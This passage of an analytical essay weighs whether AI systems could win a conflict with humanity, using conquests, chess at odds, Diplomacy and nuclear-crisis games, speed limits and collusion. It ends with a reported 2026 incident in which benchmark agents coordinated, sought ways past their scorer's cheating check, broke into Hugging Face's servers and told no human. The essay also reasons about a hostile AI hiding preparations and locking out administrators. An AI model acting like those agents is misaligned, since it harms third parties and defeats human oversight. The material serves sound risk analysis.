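One objection is that local people did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figure, 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, so 500 Spaniards did not defeat an empire on their own. He thinks this supports his argument, because Cortés turned other people's soldiers into his own and sent them against neighbouring empires as soon as the Aztecs had fallen. But the allies had their own reasons to fight. The Tlaxcalans had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and may have thought they were using Cortés. The accounts of Cortés's cunning also come largely from the Spanish, and Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs present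 the conquest as a just war and the natives as childlike.

Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac during the war. An epidemic probably also killed Atahualpa's father, and the civil war that followed between his sons had just ended when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't have been essential, because Afonso succeeded without help from it. This is reasonable, although Afonso attempted less. He took ports with the support of a fleet and more reinforcements from home, and never tried to conquer India.

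The invaders also had better technology, including steel armour, horses and ocean-going ships with cannon. They had more relevant experience too. The Spanish had been conquering Caribbean islands for nearly thirty years, and when Pizarro seized Atahualpa he was repeating what Cortés had done to the Aztec emperor Moctezuma, which the Incas apparently knew nothing about. AI might have a similar advantage, since the human writing it was trained on would cover thousands of years of human warfare, while people would have no earlier war with AI to study.

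The role of luck is the hardest to judge, because Kokotajlo's three examples are all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez had much the same weapons and background as Cortés. In 1528 he led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso also failed to capture Aden in 1513.

The conquests show that a side can win without starting with most of the resources. They are much weaker evidence that planning was the reason, since the winners all had superior weapons too. Cortés and Pizarro also faced divided opponents. Disease weakened those opponents during the war in Mexico and probably before the Spanish arrived in Peru.

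### Chess at odds

Chess tests skill without the influence of weapons, allies or disease. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers have adapted to play "at odds", meaning without some of its pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025.

The best figures for a missing knight come from the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who counted a month of games, nearly all of them fast. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes a 14-game match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, and Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports test games without either knight. The second column below uses traditional piece values, which make a full set without the king worth 39 pawns.

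| Missing from Leela's side | Material left | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 92% | Scored 92% in 1,123 games against players with an average rating of 2389, a strong master's level | Sadler |
| Rook | 87% | Beat Nakamura 9.5 to 4.5 | *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* |
| Both knights | 85% | Lost convincingly to the international master Kacper Drozdowski | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | 77% | About even in blitz with players just below international master | Leela Chess Zero |

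These results exceed what the project's own members expected in February 2024, when, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, they predicted that the version without a rook would play at a rating of about 2300 to 2500. By the end of 2025, it was beating grandmasters by wide margins. Much of the improvement came from training separate networks for particular handicaps. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes these networks as much stronger than the general program with adjusted settings.

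Sadler explains that in odds games, playing the objectively best moves matters much less to Leela's success than keeping the position tense, and that Leela often gives up another pawn or two to do so. A side that starts a knight down should lose against good enough play, so Leela has to create positions in which people make mistakes. Its success therefore depends on the opponent as well as on its own skill. Someone allowed to consult an ordinary chess program would beat it easily at knight odds. Extra time also helps people, who normally perform about 500 rating points better in slow games than in blitz. The Leela project found that this difference seemed even larger in odds games.

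So better planning can overcome a material disadvantage when the stronger side is short of time and has no computer help. But the disadvantages in these games are small compared with the one an AI side would face. Even without its queen, Leela starts with over three-quarters of its opponent's material. Even the best player, left with only a king, would lose to a competent player who still had a queen.

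Chess is also a closed game. Both players see the whole board, and neither can add new pieces, recruit a bystander or shut down the other's computer. Leela's networks could practise from the same starting positions as often as their trainers liked, but an AI system could not practise fighting a war against humanity. People who compare AI's surprising moves to those of a chess program point out that the real world would give the weaker side more ways to win. It would also give the stronger side more ways to stop it.

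AI can now win some games in which players can't see everything. In Stratego, a board wargame, neither player knows which enemy piece is which. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a program that beat the most decorated human player of all time by a large margin. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes another program, trained to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

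The humans still won 26% and 36% of those games against a superhuman opponent with no material advantage. The best chess players would win almost no games against a leading program on equal terms. A system that could attempt a takeover only once would have to take a one-in-four chance of failure seriously.

### Language models in Diplomacy and simulated crises

Each of those programs plays only one kind of game. General-purpose language models are closer to the systems people worry about, and until recently they were poor strategists. The models that *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested lost every game of chess and Connect Four against programs built to solve those games. Most of them also failed to finish a much simplified version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make and break alliances, and then reveal their moves at the same time.

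Later in 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues had models play the full game in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, and earned points for surviving, holding territory and winning early. Larger models generally scored higher, but the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small itself to play aggressively, it won nine games out of ten instead of three. A low score may therefore partly reflect a cautious default style that a different prompt could change.

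The scores measure winning, but only against a weak opponent. *DipLLM* (2025) used a harder test, without negotiation, in which a specially trained language model faced six copies of other Diplomacy programs. It won 22% of its games, whereas seven equal players would each win 14% at most. Meta's 2022 program Cicero played against people and reached human level. Duffy and colleagues cite a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to strategy and less to its skill at communicating.

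In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A side won outright if it gained enough territory.

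| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | All games against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 67% won |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 50% won |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 33% won |

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, although it had the larger nuclear arsenal, by 57% to 43%. Its opponents had come to predict that it would hold back. When a deadline approached, it escalated sharply and beat rivals that still predicted restraint. Payne concludes that superior weapons bring no advantage if the other side doesn't believe their owner will use them. Similarly, people could own every power station and still lose a conflict with AI if they were unwilling to switch any off.

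The models could deceive and often predicted each other well, but they also made serious errors. In one game, Claude was close to total victory, mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and lost to a sudden nuclear threat. In two others, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. No model made even a symbolic concession.

Payne's tournament measures winning, but its rules reward escalation because the side that chooses the more extreme action gains territory. The win rates are also imprecise, since there were only 21 games. The AI systems played only each other, so the results don't show whether any of them could have beaten an experienced general or diplomat.

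*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with humans but did not have them play against each other. Groups of students on American university courses had chosen economic, security and political actions in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one over the Arctic. Six models then received the same briefings and options. They chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Solopova and colleagues stress that these figures measure how similar the choices were, not how good the strategy was.

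The models in that study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and co-operation, while Payne's models discussed nuclear strikes as ordinary tools. Much of the difference probably comes from the settings, since Payne gave his models hostile rivals and, in many games, a deadline. Neither experiment tested an AI system with few resources against skilled humans with many, which would be the most useful test for this question.

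### Famous theorems and ordinary office work

AI has made great progress on some of the hardest intellectual problems. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems.

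In November 2026, none of six leading models could do the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a small research group, to the standard it applies to its own employees. Hong (2026) graded the models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

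*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. In general, the systems did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement.

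A likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try a huge number of approaches and discard those that fail. Nobody can check a research plan that way, let alone a plan to defeat humanity. The mathematical results therefore weaken Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy less than one might expect. A planner that mistakes its own errors for discoveries and trusts its first idea too much would be at a serious disadvantage against an opponent trying to mislead it.

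But drawing charts and planning studies isn't military strategy either, and the scores are rising fast. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI systems' work on freelance projects with a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the share of projects on which AI did at least as well rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Weak judgement in 2026 is good evidence about the systems of 2026 but much poorer evidence about superintelligence.

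### What no planner can predict

Some limits would apply to a superintelligence too. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues from chaos theory that certain predictions are impossible for any planner, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If each step multiplies an error by *r*, an initial error *e* reaches a size *E* after

log(*E*/*e*) / log *r*

steps. Heninger's example is a game of pinball. Suppose that each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by five. An error the width of an atom then grows to over two centimetres, about the width of the ball, in 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Extra intelligence doesn't help, because the missing information is about the ball and can't be worked out from anything else.

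How much chaos matters in a conflict depends on which events are chaotic. Weather is chaotic, and storms have wrecked invasion fleets. It is less clear that the fall of a government or the loyalty of an army is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Many important outcomes are easy to predict anyway, such as an army stopping when it runs out of fuel.

A good pinball player watches the ball and hits it with the flippers when it comes near, so she doesn't need to predict 12 bounces. An AI system could similarly correct its plan as events unfolded, as long as it could survive its mistakes. A plan that depends on one perfectly timed strike, such as the one in Yudkowsky's story, leaves no chance to correct mistakes. Humans could lose many data centres, or even several battles, and still try something else. But early in a conflict, before it had secure computers of its own, an AI system might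 not survive its first serious error.

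## How much does faster thinking help when physical work is slow?

An AI system that thought much faster than people did could check a plan more thoroughly before each step and correct it sooner when something went wrong. How much this would help in a conflict depends on what "faster" means. Thinking speed is how quickly one system gets through a line of thought. Project speed is how soon a group finishes a job, including the time it spends waiting. Reaction speed is how soon a side responds to its opponent's latest action.

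An AI system can write quickly but take minutes to start answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that at its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra writes 66 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read, but takes 265 seconds to start its answer. At the lowest setting, it starts within three seconds but scores lower on tests of ability. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that the wait also grows with the amount of text the model has to read first.

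### The case that speed alone would be enough

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage on speed superintelligence in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed whose friend drops a teacup. To the mind, the cup takes hours to fall, which leaves time to order a replacement, read some scientific papers and take a nap. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

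The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar comparison in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He shows people a slow-motion video in which a crowd hardly moves, then asks them to imagine AI systems that make decisions 10 million times faster than humans. In one year, such systems would have the equivalent of 10 million years to think. People would be like plants or rocks to them, and the systems could take people apart for fuel once they had built a machine to do it. Critch has tried the argument on about 30 people and finds it more persuasive than a single takeover story. But the argument leaves out how long the machine would take to build, and several commenters objected that the video makes people more likely to forget such delays.

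In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives better evidence from contests in which each side reacts to the other and the faster side can win without being more intelligent. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it sees which shape the human is forming and makes the one that beats it. A share trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, could direct its units so quickly that researchers limited its speed.

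However, all of them start with equipment that can act as soon as they decide. A commenter on Critch's post points out that the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so flying a drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI system that hijacked a drone could choose targets sooner, but the drone would fly no faster.

### How fast current models think

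The largest speed ratios come from comparing electronic parts with neurons. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if reproducing one firing of a neuron took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They are arguing about what physics allows, so the figure doesn't measure how fast any existing system thinks.

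Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, explains why existing systems are so much slower than their transistors. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A typical large model needs about 200 big calculations in sequence for each token. The kind of chip Erdil examined takes at least 100 microseconds to do one of them efficiently, so each token takes at least 20 milliseconds or so, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks more than 20 million times in that time.

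Leading models on standard services still run at close to Erdil's figure. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 55 to 69 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking works out at about eight tokens a second, so this is seven or eight times human speed. Special hardware can make models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or about 90 times human speed. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports over 1,000 tokens a second for a smaller model.

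Tokens per second can also overstate how fast a model works if it needs many tokens for a task. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a human an hour of software work. Generated one after another, those tokens would take between 28 minutes and four and a half hours at 60 tokens per second, or 2 to 22 minutes at 750. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but these speeds are far below 10,000 times human speed.

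Future systems could be much faster. Gwern suggests that shorter reasoning, smaller models and chips built for a single model might together cut the time an AI takes to write a program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. But the first AI able to plan a takeover might not be fast. In the discussion of Erdil's essay, one participant recalled that in 1997 ordinary computers could match the best chess players only when given far more time.

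Speed could favour humans at first. A commenter on the essay who works on AI chips calculated that a machine running GPT-3.5 about a million times faster than a brain would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil considered the design speculative, partly because signals would take time to cross such a large machine. If very fast AI needs rare hardware, an escaped system on stolen or rented chips would think more slowly than the AI systems people use to search for it. Humans would not have this advantage if the hostile system was already running on the fast machines, or if they couldn't trust the AI they ran there.

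### What thinking has to wait for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and he expects extra intelligence to meet similar shortages. He names five limiting factors:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, and one experiment often can't begin until another has finished.
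- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down the use of new inventions.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing requires a minimum amount of energy.

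Amodei is mainly describing AI that respects human rules. A hostile system would have much less reason to follow them and could develop a weapon without waiting for approval, while people developing a defence might still have to wait. The other four factors would limit both sides.

Amodei also thinks that slow thinking causes some of the delays people blame on experiments. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He expects AI to find ways round many of the limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with quicker laboratory tests. This would help an AI side much more if it could prepare undisturbed for years than if people were already trying to shut it down.

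### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law applies to faster thinking as well as to extra processors. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a campaign would take people ten months, six for thinking and four for physical work. An AI side that thought 100 times faster would finish the thinking in under two days, but the campaign would still take just over four months, so it would be only about 2.5 times as fast. Thinking 10,000 times faster would save less than two more days.

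| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times faster overall | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |

Faster thinking helps much more with an attack that is almost wholly digital. If 99% of the work is thinking, a break-in that would take human hackers a month would take about 14 hours for an AI that thinks 100 times faster. The other 1% limits the whole attack to a 100-fold speedup, however fast the AI thinks.

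Digital work involves waiting too. Cerebras, which makes the chips for OpenAI's Ultrafast service, tested the service on a set of professional tasks. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the model finished them 5.6 times faster, although it can produce tokens up to 14 times faster. If it did run 14 times faster in the test, the formula implies that producing tokens had originally taken about 88% of the time. The rest presumably went on steps such as running programs and opening files. Even an infinitely fast model would then have finished the tasks only about nine times faster.

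The formula assumes that faster thinking leaves the amount of physical work unchanged, which may be wrong. During a three-week experiment, a mind running at 100 times human speed would have the equivalent of almost six years to plan its response to every possible result, so it might need fewer experiments. If better planning cut the physical work in the ten-month campaign from four months to two, the campaign would run almost five times as fast as at human speed. The AI side would therefore gain far more by avoiding physical work than by thinking faster still. MIRI's claim that a superintelligence could manage with few tests matters more here than its claim about 10,000-fold speed.

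### How long people take to respond

An attack succeeds if it does lasting harm before the defenders notice it, decide what to do and do it. Computers can already attack faster than people can do any of these things. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected about 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. But it spread because many administrators had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

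Human attackers can exploit the same kind of delay without superhuman speed. In March 2017 a fix became available for a flaw in software that the credit-reporting company Equifax used. The flaw was still unpatched at Equifax in mid-May, when attackers used it to get in. Equifax noticed them on 29 July, about 11 weeks later.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows that faster thinking can make little difference in a physical emergency. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. By 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalised a vaccine design, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until 18 December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 11 months. To save much more, it would have needed to shorten the trials and the manufacturing.

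Eleven months was extremely quick. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Legislation can be slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway between those dates. Amodei warns that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to his "country of geniuses".

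Legislatures can act much faster once they agree there is an emergency. The US president declared one over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020, and two weeks later signed a relief law worth about $2 trillion. Much of the usual delay comes from deciding whether a problem is urgent, and a hostile AI could prolong that stage by keeping its behaviour ambiguous.

People can also respond at machine speed to dangers they have foreseen, by automating the response in advance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because of automated trading. A rule built into the exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds without anyone's approval, and prices soon began to recover. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers use the Ultrafast service to investigate failures in their systems but still decide on the fixes themselves. If analysis and approval each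 took 30 minutes, making the analysis 14 times faster would only cut the total from 60 minutes to about 32.

An AI's speed therefore matters less when defenders are slow to respond. If a company takes 11 weeks to notice an intruder, attackers working at human speed may already have all the time they want. If the defenders can respond within an hour, the same attackers will usually fail, but an AI that needs only ten minutes could succeed. In long campaigns, people would gain more from noticing and deciding sooner than from slowing down the AI's thinking.

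### Where speed could decide a conflict

Speed is most likely to be decisive when the fight is in software and the AI already has the access it needs. It could copy itself to other machines, lock out administrators and delete backups before anyone read the first warning. Speed could also decide a battle between similar drone forces, since the side that aimed and coordinated faster might destroy the other's drones first.

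A quick victory in software might not last. Administrators removed the Slammer worm by restarting infected machines and installing the patch, and people could cut the power or network connections to a data centre they had lost control of. To keep its gains, the AI side would have to stop them, which could require guards, weapons or the threat of serious damage.

Faster thinking helps less when the AI side has to test a new weapon, build robots and factories, or wait for people to decide. It could plan each step better, but its opponents would have months to discover what it was doing. They could also use fast AI for their own planning, though getting approvals might take them longer than the planning itself. The AI side might therefore do the slow work first, under cover of ordinary business, so that only the digital attack was left when people would have to react.

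## Would AI systems act together, and would humans?

Many AI agents would have to work towards one goal for months, without any of them revealing the plan, to prepare in secret and then attack suddenly. The argument from numbers also depends on coordination, since Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would threaten humanity only if they acted together. Humans would also find it hard to act together, because thousands of companies and nearly 200 states share control of the world's data centres, power stations and armies.

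### Why copies might co-operate, and why they might not

Copies of one model are likely to share any flaw in its goals, and they can easily pool what they learn. Each copy can also predict the others better than an outsider could. If a copy expects the others to reason just as it does, its own decision about whether to help with a joint effort is good evidence of what they will decide, so it has less reason to leave the work to them.

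Copies of the same AI model may still have different goals, because a goal can refer to the copy that has it. If each copy wants to finish its own task, the copies may get in one another's way. A copy instructed to guard a computer and a copy instructed to break into it are opponents. Systems from rival developers would have less in common and fewer ways to check each other's promises. An AI system that receives an offer of help can't easily tell whether it comes from an ally, a human investigator or a copy with orders to inform on the rest.

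Systems with different goals could still form an alliance. Suppose two AI systems want incompatible things, and humans will switch both off unless they act together. If a joint takeover would succeed half the time, and they would then toss a coin for control, each system has a 25% chance of getting what it wants, compared with no chance if it does nothing. Similar reasoning underlies Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligences would co-operate with each other and exclude humanity.

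Some of his critics reply that an AI system could just as well ally with humans. If people offered one of the two systems a 30% chance of getting what it wanted in return for exposing the other, it would do better to accept. But the system would have to believe the offer, and promises between enemies are hard to believe for the reasons Fearon gave.

### Drexler on collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers can prevent AI systems from uniting against people. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even superintelligent systems need not collude, and repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder.

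| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plan works even if some refuse to join | The plan fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few and restricted channels |
| Repeated dealings, in which each system sees what the others do | One-off decisions that the others can't easily observe |
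| Every system knows all this about the situation | Systems lack such knowledge |

Drexler proposes that developers build the conditions on the right into ordinary products. Several AI systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. Humans would use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while other systems checked the budget and the results. A critic that kept quiet about a dangerous plan would risk another critic reporting it.

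The strength of this protection depends on how independent the systems are. If each of *n* systems keeps a secret with probability *q*, and they decide independently, the secret survives with probability

*q*ⁿ.

When *q* is 99%, ten systems keep the secret about 90% of the time and 100 systems about 37%. With 1,200 systems, the chance is roughly one in 170,000. But if all the systems are copies that decide the same way, 1,200 of them are no more likely to reveal the secret than one is. Drexler accepts that people should sometimes treat copies as a single source of information, and wants the critics to differ from the systems they criticise.

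He claims only that *some* arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of systems colluding can't refute him. Critics doubt that companies will use such arrangements. Many systems work over the open internet, where it is hard to restrict what they tell each other, and running huge numbers of copies of a few models is convenient. Developers also want agents that work well in teams. After OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as "not so surprised" that the agents had colluded, because collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry.

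### The Hugging Face incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and used them to organise several large projects. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their report in August.

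The agents' co-operation began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks, the flaw can't be used in the required way. On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to get past one.

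They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others soon stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% took part. OpenAI reports that its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of software.

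### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that posted it but a much larger computing budget. The older agent sent the new one its notes and unfinished projects. Nobody had put the new agent in charge, but it sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often gave parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as the main coordinators and assigned the rest to separate "lanes".

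The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A resource could have an owner, and an agent could post HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a plan, or STOP. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

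The rules did not always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed shared work despite its HOLD.

Agents also couldn't be sure who had sent a message, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The agents took these precautions after an honest mistake, and they never had to deal with a human opponent deliberately posting false orders.

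### Agents that took risks for the group

Several projects needed an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent could learn how the scorer behaved only by submitting its answer, which ended its run, so the information would help only the other agents. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. It seems to have gone ahead after another agent told it that the result would save hundreds. A third agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently and was never heard from again. The others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

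These sacrifices were smaller than they might seem. Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost, because they had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One of them, which still had a very large budget, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer backed out of running its own, because it thought the risk to its task was too high and the likely benefit too small. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra says the altruism was "not absolute". Agents would accept a loss if it brought the others a large benefit, but often not if the benefit was small.

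Self-interest also explains much of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
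| Useful infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, so most of the agents would probably have had a reason to join even without loyalty to the group. But they also freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, which often tempts people in large groups.

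### The few that declined

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few acted on these doubts. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. A second decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use stolen passwords. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the email as manipulative, and the third agent obeyed, although both were using computers they had no right to use.

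Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them did so. Some thought it was not their job. Others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

Patel had expected any conspiracy among AI systems to collapse as soon as one of them informed on the rest, but he says the incident proved him wrong. If each agent had decided independently, with even a 1% chance of reporting the others, at least one would almost certainly have done so. The lack of any report suggests that the agents' decisions were not independent, and that adding more copies of a model would do little to expose a plot.

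### How far the evidence goes

The agents in this incident were unusually likely to co-operate. They all came from one developer, OpenAI, and about 95% ran on the same experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to improve "persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. Agents had also started leaving each other notes during training in May, when one asked for a missing file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

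How readily AI systems co-operate could depend on how they are trained. Cotra points out that developers train some game-playing systems by making them compete with each other. But developers could train teams of agents together and reward them only for the group's success, which she and Patel think could make the agents far more co-operative than people are.

The agents also shared a very narrow aim, which was to score well on a test, not to fight humanity. They rarely reasoned about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks. They did not have to decide who would rule afterwards or how to divide what they had won, questions that often break up human alliances. For most of the week, nobody was trying to stop them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The 11 agents that seemed most important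 to coordinating the attack had all stopped by then, and the attack soon faded. This may be a weakness of such groups, since people might be able to stop one by finding only its main coordinators.

The investigation also does not cover everything that happened. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence comes from the last week of that period. It did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

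There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse it. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

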